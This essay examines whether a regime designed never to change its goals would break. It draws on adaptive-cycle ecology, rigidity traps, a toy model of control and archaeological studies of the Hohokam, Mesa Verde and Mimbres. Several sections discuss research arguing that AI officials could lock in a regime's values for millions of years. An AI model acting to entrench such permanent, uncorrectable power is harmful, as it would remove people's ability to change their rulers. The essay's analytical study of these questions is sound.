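# Rigidity and adaptation: can a regime built never to change its goals survive a changing world?

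## What is the claim that a regime built never to change will break?

Several writers on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that future technology could let whoever holds power keep a society's goals fixed for thousands or even millions of years. Sceptics commonly object that a regime built never to change would lose the ability to cope with a changing world and would eventually break. They draw on ecology, engineering, evolutionary biology, the study of organizations and political economy, where researchers have described many systems that became fragile as they became rigid.

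The idea is much older than those theories. Edmund Burke wrote in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that a state lacking "the means of some change is without the means of its conservation", and that it might lose even the part of its constitution it most wished to keep. His examples were the Restoration and the Revolution of the seventeenth century, when England had no king. Both times, the English repaired the missing part of their constitution and kept the rest. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an essay on how AI could concentrate wealth and power, uses Burke's line as its epigraph. But Burke was advising people who wanted to preserve something, and a ruler who wants permanence could also try to follow his advice by changing a part to save the whole.

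### Regimes, goals and lock-in

A regime is a ruling person, party or institution together with the rules and forces that keep it in power. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies a regime by the rules, many of them unwritten, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlive its leader. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, succeeded him and the regime continued. The Iranian revolution of 1979, by contrast, ended a regime, and another autocracy took its place.

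Geddes and colleagues calculate that a study underestimates the stability of autocracies by about half if it treats every fallen dictator as a fallen regime. They recorded 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime. More than half of the regime breakdowns led to a new autocracy.

The people who run a regime have terminal goals, which they want for their own sake, and methods, which are the policies, techniques and organization they use to pursue those goals. A theocracy's terminal goal might be that everyone keeps the true faith. Its schools, police, taxes and alliances are methods, and the clergy could replace them all without changing that goal. The distinction can blur in practice, because officials who enforce a rule for long enough may come to value it for its own sake.

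Lock-in is a point after which some important feature of the future, such as who rules or by which values, is very unlikely to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a more exact definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call a feature locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. They also define global value lock-in as a point before which powerful actors might end up with many different values, and after which they all hold values from a much smaller set and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt a value from outside it.

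This definition concerns the probability of change, not anyone's power to bring it about. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it raises the question of who would find change impossible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill calls theirs the best definition he knows, and thinks that in some of the central cases rulers could alter society but never will. He also concedes that the definition has no sharp cutoff, since nobody has fixed how much uncertainty counts as "notable".

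A locked-in feature can be something other than a regime, such as human extinction or a set of values that persists through changes of government. A government could also last while its values change completely.

### Robustness, resilience, adaptive capacity and persistence

Researchers who study how systems survive shocks disagree about what several similar terms mean. Anderies, Folke and colleagues (2013), in *Aligning key concepts for global change policy*, complained of overlapping definitions. The systems engineer David Woods (2015) sorted the technical uses of "resilience" into four groups, including its use as a synonym for robustness. The example of a village bakery is enough to show how the main ideas differ.

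Suppose the baker keeps a generator, so the ovens stay hot when the power fails. Robustness is this ability to keep functioning under a given kind of disturbance without changing. The generator makes the bakery robust to power failures, but it wouldn't help in a flour shortage.

In ecology, resilience is how much disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into a different state. For the bakery, it is the number of bad months the savings can cover before the shop closes for good. Adaptive capacity is the ability to change one's own structure or methods when conditions change. If a supermarket across the road starts selling cheap loaves, a baker with adaptive capacity switches to cakes or starts supplying restaurants.

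Persistence just means lasting. A bakery can last forty years selling loaves that nobody likes if the baker owns the building and nobody else sells bread within ten miles. It persists even though it does its job badly, and it has never had to adapt.

The time scale affects which of these matters most. In *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks*, Yu, Rao and colleagues (2016) tie robustness to a well-defined set of disturbances that engineers can anticipate, and find it more fitting over hours or days. They argue that the ability to learn and reorganize begins to matter over decades. A regime that aims at permanence is planning for much longer than decades.

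### The argument and the reply

The sceptical argument has four steps.

1. To stay unchanged, a regime must suppress variation: rival parties, heterodox ideas, unlicensed experiments, officials who do things their own way.
2. Suppressing variation lowers the regime's adaptive capacity, because new responses come out of that variation.
3. The environment keeps producing new threats, some of them unlike anything the regime has prepared for.
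4. So the regime eventually meets a threat that it cannot handle, and it breaks.

Ecologists have supplied much of the reasoning behind step 2. Walker, Gunderson and colleagues (2006), in *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience*, compared 15 case studies from around the world. They proposed that a system copes better with shocks when it contains several species, or several organizations, that do the same job but respond differently to trouble. Managers in search of efficiency tend to see these as duplicates and remove them. The same group lists propaganda, duress and limits on freedom of association among the things that reduce resilience, since they interfere with trust and with the flow of information. (The adaptive cycle, an ecological model in which systems grow, stiffen and come apart, builds a similar loss of flexibility into a general pattern.)

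The clearest statement of step 3 comes from engineering. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that every system has finite resources and faces changing conditions, so it has boundaries and will meet events outside them. He calls a system brittle if its performance then drops suddenly instead of declining gradually. Better forecasting of familiar dangers is only a partial remedy, because some of these events show that the planners' understanding of the world was wrong. Woods also thinks that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realize.

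Some threats come from people who learn. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that systems for predicting dissent will always make some errors, in part because citizens adapt to surveillance. If so, a regime's controls help to produce behaviour that they fail to detect.

People who think a permanent regime is possible answer that only its goals need to stay fixed. Its technology, tactics and organization can still change, so it need not lose the adaptive capacity that step 2 describes. Human rulers have trouble keeping a regime's goals fixed because they die and because the subordinates who improvise on their behalf have their own aims. AI officials might not have these problems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in their Forethought paper that once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, it will be feasible to build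 institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of values for millions of years. Such institutions would keep learning about the world and could consult copies of the original system to catch any drift in their goals. The three claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it. They also warn that if an AI's goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning new things could change them.

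### What "break" might mean

Step 4 ends with the regime breaking, and sceptics do not always make clear which of three quite different outcomes they have in mind.

The regime may fall, as Hitler's Reich did after 12 years, though he had meant it to last a thousand. It may last but perform badly, like the bakery with the loaves nobody likes. Ecologists use "regime" for any self-maintaining state of a system, and Walker and colleagues give harsh dictatorships and desertified parts of the Sahel as examples of undesirable regimes that can be very resilient. Or the regime may last while its goals drift, until the same party is pursuing something its founders never wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession, the handover from one leader to the next, was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

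An argument that no tyranny can last forever has to show that the regime will fall, or at least drift into something better. Low adaptive capacity most directly predicts that a regime will perform badly, which is no comfort to the people living under it. A badly performing regime falls only if somebody or something is strong enough to topple it.

Even if a regime falls, its values may survive, because its successor may share them. Judging by the figures from Geddes and colleagues, most autocracies that fell were replaced by another autocracy, although some of the new regimes, such as Iran's, had very different aims from the ones they replaced.

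Goal drift is a separate problem, and a regime that adapts well may be more exposed to it than one that stagnates. Each new method or fact gives people a chance to reinterpret what the regime is for. Some sceptics therefore argue that a regime that does not learn will lose to opponents who do, while one that learns fast enough to beat them will not keep its original goals. The reply about AI officials is meant to answer the second half of this dilemma, so it requires evidence that AI systems can learn well without their goals changing.

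### Which steps are open to evidence

Step 1 depends partly on what "unchanged" means. If it means unchanged in every respect, a regime that lets variation spread has already changed, so the step is true but trivial. Hardly anyone proposes a regime that never changes at all. If only the goals have to stay the same, step 1 becomes the empirical claim that rulers cannot protect their goals without also suppressing new methods. The history of real institutions and experiments on AI systems both bear on that claim.

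Step 2 is empirical and hard to test. Yu and colleagues note that researchers can easily monitor how well a system performs but struggle to quantify its adaptive capacity, and can often measure its resilience accurately only after it has failed. Explaining a regime's collapse by its inability to adapt is circular if the collapse is the only evidence of that inability. A fair test needs a measure of rigidity from before the shock and must include rigid regimes that survived. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that their own ideas had received little testing, and called them "propositions" because they were too loosely defined to count as formal hypotheses.

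Step 3 is also empirical, but it concerns the regime's surroundings. So far, new threats have always kept appearing. MacAskill, in his Forethought essay, replies that past turbulence need not continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still ends with the ball in one slot. Foreign rivals, new technologies and the deaths of rulers have caused much of the turbulence so far, and he thinks a dominant power with advanced technology might face none of them. That would be very hard to achieve. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, a regime would have to end external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, and no totalitarian state has come close.

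Step 4 looks like a simple deduction. Suppose a regime has a 1% risk each year of meeting a threat that destroys it. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. A smaller risk only delays its destruction, provided that the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero.

The conclusion fails without that condition. If the risk is 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. MacAskill describes one way this could happen, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses the time to make itself secure for another twenty, then uses those to secure forty more. The "eventually" in step 4 therefore depends on the factual assumption that the yearly danger to a rigid regime does not fade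 towards zero.

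## What is a rigidity trap, and does the theory predict collapse?

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling gave a reason to expect rigid systems to face more danger as they age. In 1986, after years of studying managed ecosystems, he described a general pattern in them, the adaptive cycle. In this cycle, success makes a system richer and more tightly organized, and the tight organization then makes it fragile. Researchers have since applied the cycle to fisheries, companies, economies and societies.

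### The adaptive cycle

A forest that burns from time to time goes through all four phases of the cycle. In the growth phase, after a fire, grasses and seedlings spread over the open ground, where the first to arrive find light and food. If one species fails, another soon fills the gap.

The conservation phase follows and can last a very long time. The trees close their canopy, lock up much of the nutrient supply in their wood and shade out newcomers. A few species that use light and soil efficiently take over, and dead branches and needles pile up beneath them.

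The next phase is release, which ecologists also call collapse. A fire that would once have stayed in the grass now has enough fuel to reach the treetops, and within days it releases what the forest took a century to store. During reorganization, seeds buried in the soil compete for the bare ground with seeds blown in from neighbouring woods. Newcomers have their best chance at this point, so the forest that grows back may differ from the one that burned.

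Holling located a system within the cycle by three properties. Potential is its stock of accumulated resources, such as biomass, nutrients or capital, which limits what it could turn into. Connectedness is how tightly its parts control one another. In a highly connected system, internal processes govern most of what happens and dampen variation from outside. The third is resilience in the ecological sense.

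Potential and connectedness rise through the growth and conservation phases, while resilience falls. *Measuring system resilience through a comparison of information- and flow-based network analyses* (2024) attributes this fall to the system's internal structure becoming more rigid as it becomes more efficient, which leaves the system highly vulnerable late in the conservation phase. *Modeling social resilience* (2023) explains that a tightly organized system has fewer ways to respond to trouble than a loosely connected one, which can vary widely. After a collapse, the rigid structure dissolves and resilience rises again.

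People can make the pattern worse by trying to stop it. Suppose that dead wood builds up at one tonne per hectare a year and a small fire burns it off every ten years, so there are never more than ten tonnes per hectare to burn. If crews put out every small fire for eighty years, the forest will seem unusually stable, but the dead wood will reach eighty tonnes per hectare. The next fire that escapes the crews will kill trees that had survived many earlier fires.

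But the collapse in this example depends on dead wood building up. If the crews also haul it away, they can keep putting out fires without causing a disaster later. Anyone who applies the cycle to a government therefore has to identify something dangerous that accumulates because of the government's control and that the rulers cannot clear away.

### Panarchy

A forest contains many cycles at once. Needles last a few years, trees last a century or more, and the mix of species across a region may take thousands of years to change. In a 2002 book, Lance Gunderson and Holling gave the name "panarchy" to a nested set of adaptive cycles like this, with small, fast cycles inside large, slow ones. *Panarchy* (2020), a later review of how the concept spread, explains that each level can be in a different phase. One stand of trees can be collapsing while the forest around it stays in the conservation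 phase.

The levels usually help each other. Holling (2001), in *Understanding the Complexity of Economic, Ecological, and Social Systems*, describes a healthy panarchy as both creative and conserving. Its small, fast cycles invent and experiment, while its large, slow ones protect it from inventions that would destabilize it. So he did not think that more novelty is always better.

Two links between levels matter most in a crisis. In the upward link, called "revolt", a disturbance in a small, fast cycle spreads and brings down a larger one, as when a fire in one patch burns down the whole forest. *Resilient Biodiversity Conservation* (2025) points out that this is especially likely when neighbouring areas are connected and contain the same species at the same stage of growth. Fire is less likely to spread through a whole forest if it has a mix of old and young stands than if all its trees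 are the same age.

"Remember" is the downward link, through which a larger, slower level supplies what a damaged part needs to recover. Ecologists have documented it in detail, for example when animals or plants from intact populations recolonize a place that has lost its own. The evidence for both links comes mainly from ecology. According to *Resilient Biodiversity Conservation*, Gunderson and Holling's extension of panarchy to systems that include human societies was a hypothesis.

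Holling also applied the idea to politics. He suggested that democratic elections replace large collapses with small renewals, much as frequent small fires keep a forest from burning down. Voters can throw out a government while the constitution, a larger structure that changes more slowly, stays in place and guides the formation of the next one. The analogy is appealing but hard to test. Democracies differ from dictatorships in wealth, alliances and much else, so even if they collapsed less often, that would not by itself show that regular turnover was the cause.

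### The rigidity trap

Holling also thought that some systems stop at one point in the cycle, and he called one such condition a rigidity trap. A kingdom that lives on its silver mines could be in this trap. Its treasury is full, so potential is high. A royal board licenses every trade and expels anyone who tries something new, so connectedness is high too. The kingdom has stopped adapting, but its resilience is also high, because its silver pays for garrisons and imported grain. It survives bad harvests and rebellions that would ruin a poorer country. In a poverty trap, all three properties are low, and the system cannot gather enough resources to start growing.

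| State | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late conservation | High | High | Low |
| Rigidity trap | High | High | High |
| Poverty trap | Low | Low | Low |

This makes it hard to use the theory to predict the fall of rigid regimes. A system in late conservation is close to collapse because its resilience is low. The kingdom in the rigidity trap has the same wealth and tight control, but its resilience is high. Holling called this a "perverse resilience" because it preserves a maladaptive system. Elsewhere he equated resilience with adaptive capacity, which would imply that the kingdom is very good at adapting even though it never adapts.

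The contradiction disappears if resilience and adaptive capacity are kept separate. The kingdom has high resilience because it can absorb much disturbance, and low adaptive capacity because it has little ability to change its own methods. The harsh but resilient dictatorships that Walker and colleagues mention fit this usage. But then low adaptive capacity does not imply that collapse is near, and the table does not show how to tell from wealth and control alone whether a regime is about to fall or is stuck for centuries.

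Holling added that trapped systems are likely to contain the causes of their own destruction. The adaptive cycle gives little support for this, because it predicts collapse when resilience has fallen, and he defined the rigidity trap as a case in which resilience has not fallen. For his claim to hold, some other process would have to reduce resilience.

Fath, Dean and Katzmair (2015) argue in *Navigating the adaptive cycle* that people in a threatened organization naturally try to delay its collapse by any means, and may end up consuming the structures that keep it going. They compare this to eating the seed corn. Each rescue delays the collapse but leaves less for the next rescue and weakens the organization's ability to recover after it falls. In the silver kingdom, this would happen if the crown melted down its mining equipment to pay the garrisons.

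Rulers can behave this way, but rigidity doesn't force them to. If the mines bring in more than the garrisons cost, the crown never has to draw on its equipment. Fath and colleagues also distinguish crises that a system can tolerate, after which it regroups much as before, from those that push it into release. Their remedies for a rigidity trap include stored capital and spare capacity, and a rich regime may have plenty of both.

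They nevertheless consider release inevitable. Unlike Holling, they call rigid systems brittle, because such systems have little diversity, concentrate influence in a few hands and cannot reorganize themselves. They also redefine resilience as the capacity to get through all four phases, including collapse. By that standard, a regime that never collapsed could not show that it was resilient. Holling (2004), in *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds*, likewise describes panarchy as the process by which systems grow, adapt, transform "and, in the end, collapse". These statements make collapse part of the description of the process, so evidence about how long real systems last cannot easily test whether it is inevitable.

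Panarchy suggests another way a rigidity trap could end. The kingdom sits within larger and slower systems, such as the world price of silver or the balance of power among its neighbours, and a change there could overwhelm the regime even if nothing inside the kingdom weakens it. In that case the cause of the collapse is outside the regime, and rigidity only explains why the regime failed to respond.

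### Carpenter and Brock's model

The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and the economist William Brock tried to make the argument more rigorous in *Adaptive Capacity and Traps* (2008), when there were few formal models of adaptive capacity. Their model relates adaptive capacity to the strength of control and produces a trap at each extreme.

In a rigidity trap, self-reinforcing controls leave a system without the flexibility it needs to adapt. This loss of adaptive capacity raises the risk of a catastrophic breakdown. In a poverty trap, connections are so loose that nobody can bring ideas and resources together to solve a problem. Outside shocks and swings in internal demand set off pulses of adaptive capacity. Carpenter and Brock find that such a pulse may pull the system out of a poverty trap, so a disturbance can help a society that is too disorganized to act.

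A toy formula, not theirs and far simpler, shows how both too little and too much control can hurt adaptation. Let *c* be the strength of control, from 0 to 1. Adapting takes new ideas, which become scarcer as control tightens, so let their supply be 1 − *c*. It also takes enough coordination to put people and money behind one of those ideas, so let coordination be *c*. If adaptive capacity is the product, *c*(1 − *c*), it peaks at 0.25 when control is 0.5 and is only 0.09 when control is 0.1 or 0.9.

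Suppose that a society breaks if a shock is larger than the sum of its adaptive capacity and its reserves. Without reserves, a society with control at 0.9 breaks under any shock above 0.09. With reserves of 0.5, like the silver in the kingdom's treasury, it can withstand shocks of up to 0.59, while a flexible neighbour with no reserves can withstand only 0.25. The rigid society may therefore outlast its neighbour, although it could withstand shocks of up to 0.75 if it relaxed its control to one half.

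Carpenter and Brock's result is therefore compatible with Holling's persistent trap. Too much control makes a society more likely to break, but the likelihood may still be small. Whether that likelihood grows depends on the society's reserves and the shocks it faces. If a tightly controlled society uses 0.01 more each year than it takes in, its reserves of 0.5 run out after 50 years. If it breaks even, its reserves never run out, and only a shock above 0.59 can destroy it. Sceptics who say that rigid regimes must fall need evidence that real regimes run down their reserves, or that shocks of every size keep coming.

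The model cannot provide that evidence. It shows that control can lead to breakdown under a particular set of assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for any real country. Carpenter and Brock present it as a building block for more detailed models of particular regions.

### Can anyone test the cycle?

*Panarchy*, a review, recalls that Gunderson and Holling called panarchy a metaphor of what might be rather than a theory of what is. As a metaphor, it can suggest good questions, and the review credits it with inspiring assessments of resilience and guiding decisions. But a metaphor doesn't make predictions that could turn out false, so panarchy cannot show that a given regime will fall.

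The problem is that almost any history fits the theory. If an old, rigid system collapses, it has moved from conservation to release. If it lasts for centuries, it is in a long conservation phase or a rigidity trap. If it changes gradually, small renewals are delaying the large one. The theory doesn't specify a time by which collapse must come.

The theory can also fit collapses with quite different causes. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* (2025) uses it to interpret the fall of the early Piast state, which had grown through escalating violence and extraction. The state had too few restraints on its expansion and apparently never reached a stable balance.

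Researchers also disagree about what the parts of the model mean. Holling linked adaptive capacity to resilience, whereas *Modeling social resilience* matches potential to adaptivity and connectedness to robustness. On that reading, a rich and tightly controlled society would be both adaptive and robust, which is nearly the opposite of how sceptics see rigid regimes. The shape of the cycle is also disputed. Fath and colleagues use a revised diagram because Holling's original shows a rise late in the collapse that they find inexplicable.

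Graeme Cumming and John Collier made a more constructive criticism in *Change and Identity in Complex Systems* (2005). They found the adaptive cycle compelling and widely applicable, but pointed out that some systems don't follow it. They described five alternative models of how complex systems change, and also asked what makes a system the same system over time. That question matters for regimes because, if a ruling party abandons its economic policy but keeps its leaders, one historian might record a collapse and a reorganization while another records decades of continuity. A researcher therefore has to decide what would count as the end of a regime before asking whether the cycle fits it.

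Shana Sundstrom and Craig Allen defend the cycle as a generic feature of complex adaptive systems and more than a metaphor, because several measures from information theory and thermodynamics capture parts of it. Angeler, Allen and colleagues made an early attempt to test its premises in *Quantifying the Adaptive Cycle* (2015). They studied the microscopic algae of the Baltic Sea, which bloom each spring and again each summer. They predicted that the two blooms would be distinct communities, that each bloom would follow a similar course from year to year, and that the species in them would nonetheless change over the long term. The data confirmed all three predictions.

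The study supports the idea that communities grow, break up and reorganize in a regular way. It is much weaker evidence about rigidity, because it did not compare rigid communities with flexible ones to see which lasted longer. Spring blooms end partly because the algae use up the nutrients that built up over the winter, and the seasons restart the process every year, whereas institutions have no comparable cycle.

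Later researchers have tried to measure the three properties directly. Castell and Schrenk (2020), in *Computing the adaptive cycle*, did so for a genome, a plant system and the economic crisis in Europe. Ammar, Puntila-Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty, variability, and resilience*, adapted the method to the food web of the Finnish Archipelago Sea. Their computer model has 28 groups of living things, from algae to seals and birds. They calibrated it on monitoring data up to 2018 and ran it forward to 2090 under 16 combinations of climate, nutrient pollution and fishing. Compared with climate and nutrients, fishing had a fairly minor effect on the food web's structure and resilience.

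The measures they used start from the flows of energy through the web. Write *T*ᵢⱼ for the flow from group *i* to group *j*, *T*ᵢ for everything that leaves *i*, *T*ⱼ for everything that enters *j*, and *T* for the total of all flows. Each sum runs over every flow:

- Potential is the web's "capacity", C = −Σ *T*ᵢⱼ log(*T*ᵢⱼ / *T*).
- Connectedness is its "ascendency", A = Σ *T*ᵢⱼ log(*T*ᵢⱼ*T* / *T*ᵢ*T*ⱼ), which is high when a large amount of energy moves along a few fixed paths.
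- Resilience is its "overhead", R = −Σ *T*ᵢⱼ log(*T*ᵢⱼ² / *T*ᵢ*T*ⱼ), which is high when there are many alternative paths.

Suppose a food web has two prey species, which each pass on 50 units of energy, and two predators. If each predator eats only one kind of prey, then with logarithms to base 2 the capacity is 100, the ascendency is 100 and the overhead is 0. When one prey species dies out, its predator starves. If each predator instead takes half its food from each prey species, the capacity is 200, the ascendency is 0 and the overhead is 200, and both predators still have food when one prey species dies out.

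In both webs, as in every network, capacity (potential) equals ascendency (connectedness) plus overhead (resilience), because the formulas for ascendency and overhead add up to the formula for capacity. So for a given potential, more connectedness means less resilience by definition. Studies that use all three measures therefore cannot provide evidence that tight organization makes systems fragile.

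The same arithmetic limits what we can learn about rigidity traps from these measures. Ascendency and overhead cannot both make up most of a system's capacity, but a system can score high on all three in absolute terms if it is large or has many parts, since doubling every flow doubles every score. Some rigid systems may survive partly because they are big enough to have many alternatives in reserve, even though most of what they do runs along fixed channels.

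Ammar and colleagues show how to apply the cycle to a modelled ecosystem, but they assume that ecosystems follow it and don't test whether they do. They identified reorganization by combining the network measures with points where the mix of species moved outside its past range, then labelled the other phases from Gunderson and Holling's descriptions. They also note that an invading species, like a genetic mutation, may help a system adapt or may seriously damage it. A regime that keeps out everything new therefore avoids some harmful changes, but it also misses some that could help it adapt.

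The measuring tools are still improving. *Operationalizing vulnerability and resilience interdependencies in drought risk management*, published in June 2026, describes extending them into a more standardized method for a broader range of systems. Two months later, *Sustained resilience as a unifying property of cities and the built environment* still described panarchy as a theoretical language that lacks an explicit framework for measuring how resilience and sustainability develop together over a system's life. Testing Holling's remark about the seeds of destruction would require measurements of rigidity from before the crisis. Archaeologists have tried something close to this with past societies.

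## Did more rigid societies in the past suffer worse collapses?

Archaeologists can compare how rigid a past society was with how it ended. A few have done so to test the idea of the rigidity trap, in which a tightly controlled system persists even though it no longer adapts.

Rigid societies might end sooner than flexible ones, or they might end more painfully, with more hunger, violence and flight. These don't always go together, because people who cling to a failing way of life may delay its end and make it worse. Archaeologists have mostly tested whether rigid societies end more painfully, but arguing that no regime can be permanent requires evidence about whether and when they end.

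### Three societies in the American Southwest

*Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest* (Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues, 2008) provides the most direct test. It compares the Mimbres of New Mexico, the people of the Mesa Verde region in and around Colorado, and the Hohokam of southern Arizona. All three were farming societies without cities or a state, and each went through a transformation, a major change in how and where people lived.

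The researchers used ten variables to judge how severe each transformation was. These covered the number of people affected, how far they were cut off from their homeland, how much their culture changed, and how much they suffered from disease and violence. For each variable, the researchers ranked the three societies from 1 (mildest) to 3 (most severe), allowing ties.

Ten more variables measured rigidity, grouped under integration, hierarchy and conformity. The signs of integration were large settlements and a few shared public buildings. The signs of hierarchy were unequal houses and burials, and walls that kept most people out of ceremonial places. The signs of conformity were decorated pottery and house layouts that varied little.

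The Mimbres had the mildest transformation. Under climatic and social stress in the early 1100s, they left their large villages for small hamlets and gave up their famous painted pottery. Many stayed in the region or came back within a generation or two, and their skeletons show no clear sign of disease or malnutrition.

At Mesa Verde, people crowded into the centre of the region during the 1200s, and some households gained better access to stored food than others. A major drought began late in the century, and during it attackers killed at least 41 people at the village of Castle Rock Pueblo. By about 1290 almost everyone had left.

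The Hohokam declined slowly. More than 90% of the people in their core area lived in large settlements fed by a huge network of canals. Skeletons from one of these settlements, Pueblo Grande, show anaemia, bone loss and short lives. By 1450 the canal system was gone, and the pottery and formal architecture that archaeologists call Hohokam had virtually disappeared.

| Average rank (1 to 3) | Mimbres | Mesa Verde | Hohokam |
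|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the transformation | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Rigidity, overall | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Integration only | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Hierarchy only | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Conformity only | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Hegmon and colleagues report the averages in the top two rows, which match the prediction that more rigid societies undergo harsher transformations. The other rows average their ranks within each group of variables.

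Researchers conclude that a rigidity trap contributed to the Hohokam decline, mainly because people stayed and endured terrible health for generations. Farmers could once move away with help from contacts across southern Arizona, but that network had dissolved by the Classic period, which began around 1150. The canals were also hard to move because they drew their water at nine natural reefs in the Salt River. Hunger may have made the rigidity worse, since a malnourished farmer cannot risk a new method that might fail, even if it would yield more on average. People may therefore resist innovation more as conditions get worse.

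### How strong is the comparison?

With only three cases, the rankings by rigidity and by severity of collapse would match one time in six by chance if the two were unrelated.

The ranking of the two harsher cases also depends on which variables are included. Three of the ten severity variables could not be scored for the Hohokam. On the seven that cover all three societies, Mesa Verde averages 2.3 and the Hohokam 2.4. One of the seven is population size, so a larger society's collapse scores as worse even if each person suffered no more. Without it, Mesa Verde scores slightly worse than the Hohokam, 2.33 to 2.25. The Mimbres remain well below both, so the comparison is better evidence of a contrast between one mild case and two harsh ones than of a steady relationship between rigidity and severity.

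The choice of indicators matters even more for rigidity. Hegmon and colleagues write that conformity corresponds closely to the suppression of diversity and innovation at the heart of the rigidity trap. Yet the Hohokam have the lowest conformity score of the three societies, and rank as the most rigid because of their large settlements and strong hierarchy. Both could make a society inflexible, but they don't necessarily suppress new ideas. Pottery is also a weak guide to how freely people could experiment with farming or government.

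The researchers also treat the endurance of hardship as a possible sign of rigidity, while counting disease and violence towards the severity of a collapse. They did not add endurance to the rigidity scores, but their account of the Hohokam relies heavily on it. If long suffering is taken as evidence that people were trapped, the link between rigidity and suffering is partly circular.

In *How Vulnerable Are We to Collapse?*, an article in the anthropology magazine *SAPIENS*, archaeologists mention other possible explanations of the Hohokam decline, including floods, water shortages, internal conflict and low fertility. Paul Fish of the Arizona State Museum calls overreliance on irrigation a reasonable theory, but says there are almost as many theories as archaeologists studying the question. Modern farms and cities have destroyed many of the sites that could settle it.

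Hegmon and colleagues chose all three societies because each went through a transformation. They conclude that rigidity can delay change "but not forever". Their sample cannot show this because it excludes rigid societies that never transformed. The sample also doesn't support the claim that rigid societies end sooner. The Hohokam were more rigid than the Mimbres, but their Classic period lasted about 300 years, compared with about 130 for the Mimbres Classic.

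### Eighteen transformations

Ten years later, two of the same archaeologists compared many more cases in *The human experience of social transformation* (Hegmon and Peeples, 2018). The study covers ten transformations in the Southwest and eight in the North Atlantic, including the Norse settlement of Iceland and the end of the Norse colony in Greenland. Specialists scored each one from 0 to 1 on 15 variables. Two of these, the breakdown of institutions and the loss of population, identify what most people would call a collapse. Six describe changes that might be good or bad, such as immigration or new forms of household. The other seven measure declines in human security, including food shortages, violence and the disintegration of communities.

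Institutional breakdown and depopulation tended to occur together, and both coincided with large declines in security. The link was strongest for food, the environment and community life, and much less consistent for violence. Part of the link is true by definition, because a community cannot survive if everyone leaves.

Hard times did not always bring a breakdown. Iceland suffered severe winters and starvation between 1250 and 1300, but its people managed the crisis under a new legal and administrative system. Hegmon and Peeples take cases like this as a sign that smaller, earlier changes can prevent a later collapse. That is plausible, but they scored what changed during each transformation, not how rigid each society was beforehand, so their study cannot confirm the earlier result.

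There is a hint that more rigid societies suffered worse collapses. Four transformations combined severe institutional breakdown with heavy depopulation. Their seven security scores add up to 2.0 for the Mimbres, 2.25 for the Greenland Norse, 5.0 for the Hohokam and 5.25 for Mesa Verde, where 7 would be the worst possible total. Andrew Dugmore, a geographer who studies the Norse, told SAPIENS that they were "quite adaptable". They took up seal hunting soon after they arrived and managed their reindeer sustainably for almost 500 years. The Mimbres and the Norse, the two societies that specialists describe as flexible, therefore had the less painful endings, but the specialists already knew what had happened when they described them.

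The Norse case also shows that flexibility does not guarantee survival. The colony had disappeared by the late 15th century, after Greenland cooled, Europeans lost interest in its walrus ivory, and the Inuit competed with the Norse for resources.

A better design would compare how different societies coped with the same kind of shock. Peter Peregrine did this in a study cited by Hegmon and Peeples. He analysed 33 societies that had faced climate-related disasters and concluded that those with wider political participation were more resilient. Participation is only one part of flexibility, but because he selected societies for the disaster they faced, his sample could include some that came through it well.

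### Warning signs before the end

Other researchers have looked for signs that a society was losing resilience before its transformation, using the idea of critical slowing down from the study of complex systems. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, so each year resembles the previous one more closely and the swings around the trend grow larger.

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares Mesa Verde with the Zuni region of New Mexico. Both were transformed in the 1200s. Between about 1260 and 1300, the whole Zuni population moved from small, scattered buildings into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms. They stayed in the region, and there is no evidence of violence.

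Settlements became much more unequal in size before the transformations at both Zuni and Mesa Verde. Public plazas also came to vary more in size, but only at Mesa Verde, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that religious and political institutions were splitting into factions. Zuni builders stopped using ceremonial buildings with restricted access after 1275, while such buildings still made up 44% of the communal structures in central Mesa Verde just before people left.

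This fits poorly with the theory that variety protects a society. Mesa Verde had the greater variety of institutions, and its people were trying out new kinds of village and religious building shortly before the collapse. Zuni became more uniform and more concentrated, which would have raised its rigidity score for integration in the 2008 study, yet it survived peacefully. The evidence on hierarchy fits the theory better, since Mesa Verde kept its exclusive institutions and fared worse.

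The amount of farmland may also explain the difference between Zuni and Mesa Verde. Warmer and drier conditions opened new uplands to Zuni farmers, while crowding and climate change left each person at Mesa Verde with less land to farm. Spielmann and colleagues argue that the environment cannot be the whole cause, because everyone left Mesa Verde even though some people could have kept farming there.

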